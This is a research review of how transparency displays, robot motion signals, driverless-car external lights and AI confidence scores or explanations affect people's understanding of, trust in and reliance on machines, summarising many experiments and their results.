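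*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews simulator experiments from three military research programmes that used the model. In one, participants watched for threats while keeping track of a robot "mule" that carried supplies for an infantry squad. In another, participants guided a convoy with the help of RoboLeader, a program that recommended route changes. The third used a planner that proposed how to send groups of unmanned vehicles on missions. *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), by Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, reports the first planner experiment, which Stowers and colleagues repeated with a slightly different display.

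| Experiment | Information added to the display | Effect on performance | Effect on workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot mule | Predicted outcomes | Better understanding of the robot's reasons and better predictions | None |
| Robot mule | Uncertainty | No further gain | None |
| RoboLeader, first experiment | The reason for a new route | Better route choices and less complacency | None |
| Mission planner, Mercado and colleagues | Reasons, then predicted outcomes with uncertainty | Better decisions with each addition | None, and no slower |
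| Mission planner, Stowers and colleagues | Predicted outcomes, then uncertainty | Best decisions with all the information | None, but slower responses |

The workload results are better than Chen and colleagues expected, but the 2018 review also cites an experiment by Helldin and colleagues in which information about a sensor's accuracy and uncertainty improved performance, although it slowed decisions and increased workload. Many of the participants in these experiments were not professionals; the first planner experiment used students. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues did test professionals, asking 34 ship's navigators to interpret an automated collision-avoidance system in 16 traffic situations, with four levels of transparency. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe's dissertation on this research, reports effects on situation awareness and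 task performance but none on workload.

The planner experiment shows how a display can help someone catch a machine's mistakes. In three of every eight missions, the planner's top recommendation was wrong because it lacked outside information, such as intelligence reports or what the commander intended. Participants were best at accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones when they had the fullest display. They could see what the planner had considered, compare it with what they knew and notice what was missing.

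More detail can also undo the benefit, as it did with RoboLeader. Participants made better choices when it gave a reason for a new route, such as dense fog ahead. When it also said how old the information was, for example an hour, they did about as badly as people who got no reason. The researchers think the extra detail was hard to interpret. After an hour, the fog could have cleared or thickened.

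Participants given no reasons or too much detail also reported more trust in RoboLeader than the group that performed best. A designer who chose the display with the highest trust ratings would therefore not have chosen the one that led to the best performance. In a second experiment, where participants could see information about both the old and new routes, the reasons seemed to harm people prone to complacency more than they helped anyone.

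### A healthcare robot that contradicts its user

An explanation may change what people think has gone wrong without clearly changing what they do about it. Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should I Believe?*, showed 176 people online videos of a healthcare robot in a family's home. The robot tells a user at 4 pm that it is time for their medication, but the user remembers that the right time is 5 pm. In the low-transparency version, the robot only repeats its information. In the high-transparency version, it explains where the information came from, including a change made to the schedule on an iPad through the family's shared account. The researchers also varied how sociable the robot was.

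Participants said what they would do in the user's place. Of the 166 who chose one of the two times, 68% followed the robot.

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the robot, of those who chose 4 pm or 5 pm | 61 of 83 (73%) | 52 of 83 (63%) |
| Thought the user had probably made a mistake | 50% | 22% |
| Thought someone else had probably changed the information | 5% | 35% |

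The explanation strongly affected what participants believed. Half of those who didn't get it blamed the user's memory or another mistake by the user, while those who did most often believed that someone else, such as a partner or a child, had changed the robot's information. This belief is safer because it gives the user a reason to ask the rest of the family before taking the medicine.

The effect on decisions was less clear. Fewer people followed the robot when it explained itself, but the 10-point difference could be chance. Given the size of the groups, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 25 points to a slight rise, so transparency may have reduced reliance by an amount the study was too small to detect. Neither transparency nor sociability measurably affected participants' trust ratings.

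Wang and colleagues describe a tendency towards overtrust in both versions. The overall figure of 68% is weak evidence for this, because the video did not show which time was correct. Someone who believes that a medical record is more reliable than memory may reasonably follow the record. The choices of people who suspected a fault are better evidence. Of the 35 participants who blamed the robot, for example for a malfunction or incorrect settings, 16 still chose to take the medicine at 4 pm, as did 12 of the 35 who thought someone else had changed the information.

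The questionnaire also made the safest response, checking the prescription or calling a pharmacist, hard to give. The options were 4 pm, 5 pm, not taking the medicine, and "other". The safest response would have fallen under "other", which only nine people chose. Participants were deciding for a fictional patient, so nobody risked taking a dose at the wrong time.

### Whether displays teach people a robot's limits

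Someone can understand what a robot is doing and still not know when it will fail. People could learn from R5's display that it was looking for humans, but "Detect Human" lit up the same way whether or not the heat it detected came from a person. The display also didn't show what share of people the robot missed. To learn that, an observer would need to see the robot miss someone or see its test results.

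In the Bath experiments, people who saw R5's plan on a monitor, in a video or through the phone app did not rate the robot as significantly more intelligent. But they became more willing to trust it at home, even though they had received no information about its reliability. In another experiment, described on Robohub, a humanoid robot helped people make an omelette, and people tended to trust an expressive, communicative version more, even if it made mistakes. A friendly manner may therefore raise trust whatever information the robot gives.

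The mission planner provides the best evidence that displays can teach people a machine's limits, because its users became better at rejecting bad advice. Unlike R5's observers, they had a display that listed what the machine had taken into account, and they had other information to check it against. The healthcare robot's explanation gave people a reason to doubt its information but no way to find out the correct time. Explanations of AI recommendations raise a similar problem, since users often cannot check the answer themselves.

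A prediction test that included some of the robot's failures would be more direct. The researchers could ask people whether R5 would find a person lying still, a dog or someone behind a box, and then run each case. If people with the display predicted more successes but no more failures, the display would have made the robot seem more capable without teaching its limits. Recording when the same people stepped in to help would show whether better predictions led to safer behaviour.

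### What IEEE 7001 and the EU Machinery Regulation require

IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE, sets out transparency requirements for autonomous systems. It defines transparency differently for five audiences: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses in a legal case. An investigator may need a record of what the machine sensed and did, like the data from an aircraft's flight recorder. A bystander may only need to know that the machine is autonomous and what data it collects.

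The standard has a scale for each audience, from 0 (no transparency) to 5. Designers or buyers choose a suitable target for each audience, because the standard does not set one level that every machine must reach. The levels for users are roughly as follows.

| Level | What the user receives |
|---|---|
| 1 | Written information, with examples of how the system should behave |
| 2 | Interactive training for rehearsing particular situations |
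| 3 | On request, a short explanation of what the system has just done |
| 4 | On request, an explanation of what it would do in a given situation |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and circumstances |

R5's display was continuous, but it did not adapt to each user or answer questions. Level 4 may be the most useful for teaching limits, because users can ask about a dangerous situation before it happens. The answer helps only if it is accurate, and a robot that wrongly predicts its own success would mislead its user. The scale describes what designers provide, not what people learn from it, so a system could reach a high level even if its users misunderstand its explanations.

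From January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers of some machines to adapt them, where relevant, to respond to people appropriately and to communicate planned actions to operators in a way they can understand. The Regulation gives the example of "what it is going to do and why". These requirements cover machinery with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy, which in practice mostly means machines that use machine learning.

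Those words match the first two levels of the situation-awareness model but not the third. Under this clause, a robot could announce that it is about to lift a crate, and why, without indicating how likely it is to drop it. Other parts of the Regulation require manufacturers to reduce risks and warn users about those that remain. The duty to communicate planned actions appears among the ergonomic principles for reducing operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress, which may explain why it does not focus on failure.

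The robots the clause covers may also be the ones whose planned actions are hardest to describe. R5's planned actions are easy to display because its plan is fixed and its designers named every part, but such a robot would probably fall outside the clause because its behaviour does not evolve. If a robot learns its behaviour, the manufacturer must first find a reliable way to describe what it is about to do. The clause also protects only operators, who include people who install, adjust, clean, repair or run a machine, so it does not require a robot to tell a visitor in a hospital corridor which way it is about to turn.

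## Robot motion and signals that people nearby can read

Bystanders usually have no instructions or screen showing the robot's plan, so they have to predict what it will do from its movements and any lights, words or sounds it produces. People already infer goals from actions, and actions from goals, when they watch one another. Someone who sees a colleague pour beans into a grinder expects them to make coffee, and someone who knows that the colleague wants coffee expects them to go to the grinder.

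### Legibility and predictability

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that engineers had often treated as one. Legible motion lets an observer infer the goal quickly, while predictable motion is what someone who already knows the goal expects. For example, the handwriting in a diary may be predictable to friends who know the writer's usual scrawl, but still hard to read.

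The two properties conflict when possible goals are close together. The direct path to one cup may also be a good path to the cup beside it, so an observer can't tell which one the robot is reaching for until late in the movement.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give each property a score. They start from a cost, which measures how inefficient a movement looks to the observer. A long detour costs more than a direct reach. The predictability score is then

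predictability = e<sup>−cost</sup>

A movement with no cost would score 1, and the score falls towards 0 as the cost rises.

Legibility is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal during the movement, with more weight on the early moments:

legibility = sum of (weight × probability of the true goal) ÷ sum of the weights

To estimate these probabilities, the robot calculates how much of a detour its movement so far would be for each goal. Suppose reaching directly for either of two cups takes 5 units of effort. The hand has used 2, and the easiest way to finish would take 3 more for cup A and 4 more for cup B. The movement so far is no detour for A (2 + 3 = 5) but a detour of 1 for B (2 + 4 = 6). If both cups were equally likely at the start, the odds of A to B are now 1 to e<sup>−1</sup>, so the observer should give A a probability of about 0.73.

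In another invented example, a robot reaches for one of two cups, either directly or with an exaggerated swing away from the other cup. The table shows the probability an observer assigns to the true goal at four successive moments.

| Moment | Weight | Direct reach | Exaggerated reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Second | 3 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Third | 2 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Fourth | 1 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
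| **Legibility** | | **0.67** | **0.88** |

The direct reach scores (4 × 0.55 + 3 × 0.65 + 2 × 0.80 + 1 × 0.95) ÷ 10 = 0.67. The observer is almost equally sure of the goal by the end of either reach, but the exaggerated reach scores higher because it reveals the goal sooner, while there is still time to move out of the way.

The swing makes the movement less efficient and therefore less predictable. If the direct reach has a cost of 0.5 and the exaggerated one has a cost of 1, predictability falls from 0.61 to 0.37. Someone who asked for that cup already knows the goal and gains nothing from the swing. They may think the robot is malfunctioning, or they may be standing where they did not expect its arm to go.

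Exaggerating the robot's motion has other limits. If the robot reaches for the middle object of three, any swing points towards one of the others, so the direct path is the most legible. In a simulated scene with an obstacle, the method moved the path much closer to the obstacle to make the goal clearer. A robot working near people would therefore need a separate limit on how close its arm may come to them.

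### Experiments on reaching

Dragan and Srinivasa tested these ideas online with 432 people, who watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human. Some participants drew the path they expected, then rated how well the actual path matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal.

People identified the goal sooner and more accurately from the exaggerated paths, which averaged 6.75 on a combined score for speed and accuracy, compared with 5.73 for direct paths and 2.5 for random guessing. The direct paths matched expectations better for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. Both overall effects were small.

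When the researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach, all five described different paths. One thought its large hand would knock over the other object, and another thought it would move one joint at a time. The formula had assumed that everyone expects the shortest path, but people don't all expect that from an unfamiliar robot. Pagliarani and colleagues propose estimating expectations from movements people demonstrate and from the moments when they step in to correct the robot.

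A second experiment tested how much exaggeration helps. Dragan and Srinivasa showed 297 people one of seven paths for the dot, from direct to extremely exaggerated. Legibility rose with exaggeration at first, then levelled off. In a follow-up with 90 people who saw only the first half of a path, moderate exaggeration worked better than either extreme. People who saw the most exaggerated path were more likely to think the dot was heading for neither goal. The researchers therefore limit how far a robot may depart from the expected path, although the right limit will vary with the scene and the observer.

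These participants watched videos and did not have to avoid the robot or work with it. In her doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), Dragan also tested such motion in a physical task that people shared with a robot. Predictable and legible motion improved performance, made the collaboration more fluent and increased ratings of qualities such as trust and comfort.

### Showing what a robot cannot do

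A robot can make its goal clear but be unable to achieve it. If it stops when it can't lift a cup, an observer may think its software has crashed or that it is waiting for permission. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, developed a way for a robot to show through its motion what it is trying to do and why it can't.

The robot first does as much of the task as it can, for example by gripping the cup. Its hand then stays still while the rest of its arm or body moves in the direction the hand would have gone. For a heavy cup, the robot raises its elbow, as a person might when straining to lift something. For a shelf that won't move, it moves its body towards the shelf. It makes the attempt quickly, returns more slowly and repeats the sequence three times, because participants in earlier tests found this clearest.

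In the main experiment, 120 people watched videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks. Half saw these expressive attempts, and half saw the robot repeatedly approach the object and back away. In the first group, 95% ranked the correct goal highest out of four, compared with 60% in the second. The first group also understood the cause of failure better. The expressive motion helped most with pushing a shelf and less with lifting a cup, since reaching for a cup already suggests lifting it.

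Participants also rated the expressive robot as more trustworthy and were more willing to work with it. This could be reasonable, since a robot that shows its failures is easier to help. But Kwon and colleagues did not test whether participants had learned the robot's limits well enough to predict which other objects it would fail to lift.

The method covers only tasks where the robot's hand cannot move as intended. It cannot show that a robot has failed to detect someone or has a poor grip. The robot must also detect that it is stuck, so the method gives no warning of failures the robot does not detect.

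### When people step in to correct a robot

Readable motion improves safety only if people act on what they see. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm as it placed coloured shapes in matching holes. Participants could push the arm towards the right hole whenever they thought it was making a mistake. Without correction, the robot would have succeeded in 75% of its 64 attempts for half of the participants and in 25% for the others. Its motion was legible, predictable or deliberately misleading.

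People corrected the competent robot sooner than the incompetent one, although the researchers had expected them to trust it more and therefore correct it later. When the motion was legible, people stepped in after 13.6 seconds on average, with 16% of the path left. With the incompetent robot, they waited 14.8 seconds, when 4% was left.

| | Competent robot | Incompetent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 3% | 11% |
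| Successful attempts that people corrected anyway | 10% | 2% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that people held the competent robot to a higher standard and gave the incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. Workload may also have contributed, because the incompetent robot needed correcting in 48 of the 64 attempts and the competent one in only 16.

The figures for missed failures are less reliable than those for timing. If people missed 11% of the incompetent robot's failures, about a quarter of the attempts they left alone would have been failures, but the paper reports 4%. For the competent robot, its other figures imply 1%, but it reports 7%. At least one of these measures must therefore be wrong or differ from its description. A weakness of the timing analysis is that it treats repeated corrections by the same person as independent.

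Legible motion did not measurably improve people's ability to tell whether the robot would succeed, though each combination of conditions had only ten people. The result also complicates the proposal to use people's corrections to learn what they expect. If people tolerate odd movements from a robot they think is incompetent, they may leave a movement uncorrected even though they didn't expect it.

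### How displays affect crossing decisions

Pedestrians decide when to cross mostly from a vehicle's speed, distance and rolling motion, according to *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026). The slight backward rock of a car as it comes to rest can also be a signal. But a slowing car may be giving way, approaching cautiously or stopping for another reason, and a driverless car has no driver to make eye contact with. Designers have therefore proposed external displays such as light bands, words, symbols and patterns projected on the road.

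In *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian-Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction* (2021), participants strongly agreed that they felt relieved while crossing in 64% of encounters with a manually driven car, but in 24% of encounters with a driverless car that had no display. When the driverless car had a display and the researchers had explained what it meant, participants felt almost the same about the two cars.

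External displays on driverless cars can change what pedestrians intend to do as well as how they feel. *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025) reports a survey of 153 people, in which 41% said they would wait for a driverless car without a display to stop before crossing in front of it. With a display, this fell to 30%, while the share who would cross once they were sure the car had detected them rose from 22% to 28%. Crossing before the car stops saves time but leaves less room for error if the display is wrong.

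The time saved is small, about one second per crossing according to the 2026 evaluation paper, which suggests this may not justify the cost of the equipment. Some experiments found no saving. In *eHMI for All*, Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) had 40 people meet driverless cars in virtual reality as pedestrians, cyclists and drivers. A band of pulsing cyan light, which came on when a car was going to give way, made people feel safer in all three roles and raised their average trust rating from 2.97 to 3.72 out of 5. But pedestrians did not cross sooner with the light, and while drivers entered the junction 1.3 seconds sooner, cyclists entered it 1.4 seconds later.

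The cyclists' delay could be useful caution or a sign that the light was hard to interpret. The driverless car that participants had to deal with gave way to them in every scenario, so the experiment could show that the light was reassuring, but not whether people would notice if it was wrong.

### When the signal is wrong

In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 2020), 60 people each made 50 crossings in a room-sized simulator at the University of Leeds. A car approached at 30 mph, and when it gave way, a pulsing white light band often came on. In the first 36 crossings, the light came on 18 times, and the car gave way each of those times. In the 37th, the light came on but the car kept going.

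About 35% of participants walked onto the road. The light came on when the car was 38 metres away, so they had about 2.8 seconds to notice that it was not slowing down. The researchers excluded seven people who often walked in front of cars that were not stopping, so the result is not due to participants who ignored traffic throughout.

For half of the participants, the light normally came on one second before the car began to brake, and for the other half, it came on one second after. The early light made people cross sooner, and the researchers expected it to make them more vulnerable to the false signal. They found no significant difference in vulnerability between the groups, but each group had fewer than 30 people, so they could have missed a moderate difference.

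Participants knew that nothing could hit them, so fewer people might walk out on a real road. But real pedestrians could see a correct signal hundreds of times before a wrong one, so they would have longer to become complacent. A working light can also mislead people. A car may correctly signal that it is stopping for someone further down the road, and a nearer pedestrian may think the signal is for them.

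### When the signal is meant for someone else

On wider roads, a display on one car can distract pedestrians from another. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) had 45 people cross a virtual street with a driverless car in each of two lanes. Some displays gave instructions ("Walk" or "Stop"), and others described what the car was doing ("Braking" or "Driving"). Without displays, people waited 11.7 seconds on average before crossing. A display on the nearer car alone cut this to 7.6 seconds if it gave instructions and 8.9 seconds if it described the car. When both cars had displays, people waited longer than with none, between 13.4 and 15.0 seconds.

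The researchers also looked at cases in which the farther car was giving way but the nearer one was not. They counted a pedestrian as misled if that person looked at the nearer car and waited for it for less time than people normally did when the farther car had no display. The table shows how often this happened.

| Display on the nearer car, which was not stopping | Farther car showed "Walk" | Farther car showed "Braking" |
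|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 11% |
| "Stop" | 47% | 11% |
| "Driving" | 9% | 7% |

A pedestrian can't tell which lane "Walk" applies to, whereas "Braking" clearly refers to the car displaying it. Even a "Stop" sign on the nearer car did little to counteract "Walk" on the farther one, perhaps because they looked like contradictory orders. "Driving" worked much better.

Whether a description or an instruction was safer depended on whether the farther car also had a display. When only the nearer car gave way and the farther one had no display, the instruction "Walk" on the nearer car misled 42% of people, and the description "Braking" misled 16%. When the farther car had a display of either kind, "Walk" misled 4% and "Braking" about 30%. Participants rated the instructions as more useful and satisfying, so a company that chose its display by asking pedestrians might choose the one that misleads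 them more on streets where many cars have no display.

Ye and colleagues also measured the time between a pedestrian leaving a car's path and the car arriving there. In the nearer lane, this margin averaged 2.6 seconds without displays and between 1.2 and 2.0 seconds with every combination of displays they tested. They count anything under 1.5 seconds as a serious conflict. The margin shrank even when displays in both lanes made people wait longer. The participants were all in their twenties and most worked or studied in transport, so the exact percentages may not apply to children or older people. Still, many were misled despite knowing more about traffic than most pedestrians do.

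Linking the displays on several cars could prevent contradictions between them, but the combined signal still has to be clear. *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) tested a red pedestrian crossing projected onto the road to encourage caution. Half of the participants took it as a stronger warning to be careful, and the other half found it contradictory because red usually means danger or stop.

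It can also be unclear who a sound is meant for. Colley and colleagues cite earlier work in which people with visual impairments preferred clear speech to other signals from driverless cars. But everyone within earshot hears a spoken "you can cross", including people in front of a different car. "This car has stopped" would be less risky. Delivery robots can be hard to read too, as several participants in the library experiment found.

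### Learning the signals

Some displays take time to learn. In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces* (2025), driverless cars projected their intended paths onto the ground. With a single car, most participants understood the projection instinctively and walked at their normal pace. With several cars, the projections raised trust overall, but trust fell whenever a car changed what it was doing, because people could not interpret the new pattern quickly enough. Some thought they would become more confident with practice, but a pedestrian has no time to practise when a car is turning in front of them.

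A participant in Colley and colleagues' study similarly said that they had to learn what the light meant at first, but that later encounters were easier. The researchers found no measurable change in ratings or behaviour over the 18 scenarios, so any learning was either quick or too slight to detect.

People can learn what a signal means without learning when to doubt it. The participants in the Leeds experiment had read in advance that the light meant the car was giving way, and a third of them still walked in front of a car that showed the light but was not giving way. They did not check the signal against the car's speed. Kaleefathullah and colleagues conclude that people need to be taught what such displays can and cannot do, but most pedestrians will never attend a lesson. Cities could at least use posters and school road safety classes to advise people to watch the car as well as the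 light.

### The case for and against a common standard

Without a standard, each company could choose its own colours, words and timing, and pedestrians would have to learn them all. One participant in Colley and colleagues' study said different signals would be too confusing. The researchers argue that one design can serve pedestrians, cyclists and drivers, so a car wouldn't need separate displays for each. A light band also works for young children and for people who don't read the local language. A standard could also prevent clashes with existing signals. Some participants wanted the cyan light changed to amber or red, which already have meanings in traffic.

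A standard could also make errors more dangerous. If the same light appeared on every driverless car and was almost always right, people would have good reason to rely on it instead of watching the car. A standard might also fix a design in place before researchers know enough about it. Most of these experiments used virtual reality and young adults, and in the multi-lane experiments, a display that helped people with one car could mislead them when there were two.

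There is already enough evidence to standardise some things. Displays should describe what the car is doing and not tell pedestrians what to do, because a car can't determine whether the next lane is clear for them. This will work best if all driverless cars carry such a display, since pedestrians can easily compare "Braking" on one car with "Driving" on the next. Regulators should also test any proposed display with several cars, and with a false signal after many correct ones. Pagliarani and colleagues would show intent mainly through motion, and use lights and other cues only to clear up what remains ambiguous. This implies a standard for early, smooth and unmistakable braking, which would help at crossings whether or not the pedestrian knew what a light meant.

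### Police, fire crews and road workers

Unlike most bystanders, emergency crews get instructions for dealing with driverless cars. Since 2018, California has required companies that test cars without a driver to prepare a plan for police and other first responders. The plan has to explain how to reach the remote operator, tell whether the car is driving itself, turn off self-driving mode if possible, and move the car off the road. Road workers, who are not first responders, mostly have to rely on the car to recognise the cones, signs and hand signals they use for human drivers.

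Two incidents in 2025 exposed gaps in this approach. In September, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo robotaxi after it made an illegal U-turn. They could contact the company but could not write a ticket, because there was no driver to give it to. In December, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped and blocked junctions. Waymo said that its cars could treat dark traffic lights as all-way stops but sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff, and that a surge of these requests had delayed the replies.

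An officer who knows how to contact a remote operator can deal with one stopped car, but this helps much less when dozens stop at once and the operators are overloaded. A California law passed in 2024, whose requirements took effect in July 2026, addresses both problems. Police can send the company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. Companies must keep an emergency phone line open and fit their cars with a device for speaking to remote staff. Emergency officials can also order a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company must pass the order to its fleet within two minutes. Crews then don't have to deal with each car separately, but they still depend on the company's staff and communications working during the emergency.

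## Confidence scores, explanations and warnings in AI advice

Unlike robots and cars that act by themselves, an AI adviser only makes a recommendation, such as a diagnosis or an answer to a legal question, and a person decides whether to follow it. That person can stop a wrong recommendation from doing harm only if they can tell that it is wrong. Designers have tried to help by showing how confident the system is, explaining its answers and warning users about its errors.

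Researchers call reliance appropriate when people follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that studies often measure the two separately. Both matter because, if a study measured only how people respond to incorrect advice, a warning that made them reject all advice would seem to solve overreliance.

### Where a confidence score comes from

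A confidence score is an estimate of the probability that an answer is right. One way to get a score from a language model is to use the probabilities it computes for every possible next piece of text as it writes. Suppose a model answering a multiple-choice question gives the letter A a probability of 0.20, B 0.10, C 0.45 and D 0.05, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other text. The probabilities of the four letters add up to 0.80, so the confidence in C is 0.45 ÷ 0.80, or about 56%.

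In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used this method for exam questions. For short-answer trivia questions, they gave the model its own answer, asked it whether the answer was true or false, and used the probability it assigned to "true" as the score.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes two other methods: asking the model to state a percentage along with its answer, and asking the same question several times to measure how well the answers agree. Stated percentages are easy to obtain, but Steyvers and colleagues cite evidence that they are less accurate than probabilities read from inside the model.

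### What makes a score accurate

An AI's confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often its answers are right. For example, 80% of the answers scored at 80% should be correct. Researchers measure calibration by grouping answers with similar scores and finding the gap in each group between the average score and the percentage of answers that are correct. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

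A calibrated score can still be useless. Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 75 right. If it attaches a score of 75% to every answer, the score is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone find the 25 errors. A second AI also gets 75 right, but with these scores:

| Score | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| 45% | 40 | 18 | 22 |

This score is calibrated too, and it also discriminates, meaning that right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. Researchers measure discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Random scores give 0.5, and scores that always rank right answers above wrong ones give 1. The second AI gets 0.82, and the first gets 0.5.

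How a person should use the score depends on how long checking takes and how much time a missed error wastes. Suppose it takes 5 minutes to check an answer and correct it if necessary, and a missed error wastes an hour. If the score is p, checking is worthwhile when (1 − p) × 60 is more than 5, or when the score is below about 92%. With the second AI, the user spends 200 minutes checking only the 40 answers scored at 45% and loses 180 minutes to the three errors among the other answers, for a total of 380. With the first AI, every answer scores below about 92%, so the user checks all 100 and spends 500 minutes. Checking nothing would waste 1,500 minutes with either AI.

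A user who cannot check the AI's answer has to compare its confidence score with their own chance of being right. As a rough rule, someone who gets 60% of similar questions right alone should keep their own answer when the score is 45% and take the AI's when it is 95%.

Real confidence scores are less helpful than the one in the table. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), discrimination on realistic factual questions usually falls between 0.70 and 0.85. In the paper's example, a model would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. The second AI could make the same cut by withholding only 18 of its 75 correct answers.

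*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that the usual tests of calibration also miss a lot, because researchers designed them for systems that sort things into categories. They don't cover AI agents well, since an agent must repeatedly decide whether to act, gather more evidence or ask for help.

### Early experiments with explanations

Explanations seemed likely to reduce overreliance, because users who saw an AI's reasons should notice when the reasons were bad. Several early experiments found that people made better decisions when the AI explained its advice. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in those experiments was more accurate than the people it advised, so they would have done better still by following it every time. In one experiment, people identified deceptive reviews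 correctly 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was correct 87% of the time.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school entrance test. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and a confidence score, and others also saw an explanation, in the form of highlighted phrases or a short argument. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the recommendation and confidence score were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation 88%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over the confidence score alone in any of the three tasks.

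On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, which helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on that task without help, and may have learned from this to rely on it less.

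Bansal and colleagues also tried adding arguments against the AI's recommendation whenever its confidence score was low. People then agreed with that advice less often, but their final answers were no more accurate. They still had to work out the right answer themselves, and they saw no opposing arguments when the AI was confident but wrong.

### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent and don't examine what it says. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, wait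 30 seconds, or make their own choice first. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Immediate explanation | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

People who thought first were right more than three times as often when the AI was wrong, though people with no AI still did much better on those questions. Thinking first made no real difference to accuracy over all questions. A quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, so the figures imply that accuracy on the other three-quarters fell from roughly 72% to 67%. People who thought first seem to have rejected more good advice as well as more bad advice. This is worthwhile if following bad advice does more harm than ignoring good advice, as it might with a drug dose.

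Participants rated the designs that made them think as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They also trusted and liked these designs slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. As with the route planner RoboLeader, high ratings were a poor guide to performance, since people who trusted and liked the AI more tended to do worse on the questions it got wrong.

The benefit also varied between people. On the full task of choosing both the ingredient and its replacement, people who enjoy mental effort improved from 2% to 11% when the AI was wrong. Everyone else improved from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

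### The cost of checking

Buçinca and colleagues made it harder to accept advice without thinking. Another approach is to make the advice easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain from a right answer. On this view, explanations failed in earlier experiments because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, someone who has to read a passage to answer a question saves little effort if the explanation is another paragraph to read.

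They tested this idea in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In the first study, some people also saw its proposed path highlighted on the maze, and when the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path did not clearly change how often people accepted a wrong exit. On the largest mazes, which took much more effort to solve alone, it reduced this overreliance and made people's answers more accurate. In the later studies, overreliance fell further when the explanation was easier to follow, and also fell when a right answer earned more money.

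In the earlier example, if an explanation cuts the time for a check from five minutes to one, checking becomes worthwhile for any score below about 98%. The user of the second AI should then check all 100 answers, which reduces the total time from 380 minutes to 100 and lets no errors through.

However, the maze was a favourable test because the highlighted path always revealed the mistake. A chatbot's explanation of a wrong answer may have no obvious error, so a reader who does not know the subject can follow every step and still miss a false premise.

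### What users infer from a chatbot's answer

Most people who use chatbots see no confidence score, so they judge an answer by its wording. To measure how well this works, Steyvers and colleagues ran experiments in which 301 people read answers from three language models, with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, which participants could not see. The table shows how well each measure separated right answers from wrong ones (its discrimination), where 0.5 is guessing.

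| Model and type of question | Model's internal confidence | People reading its usual explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' calculations therefore contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but little of it reached readers. People also overestimated how accurate the answers were, perhaps partly because of the choice of questions. The researchers spread the questions evenly over high and low confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right, and people used to easier questions would expect more. The choice of questions does not explain why people had so much trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

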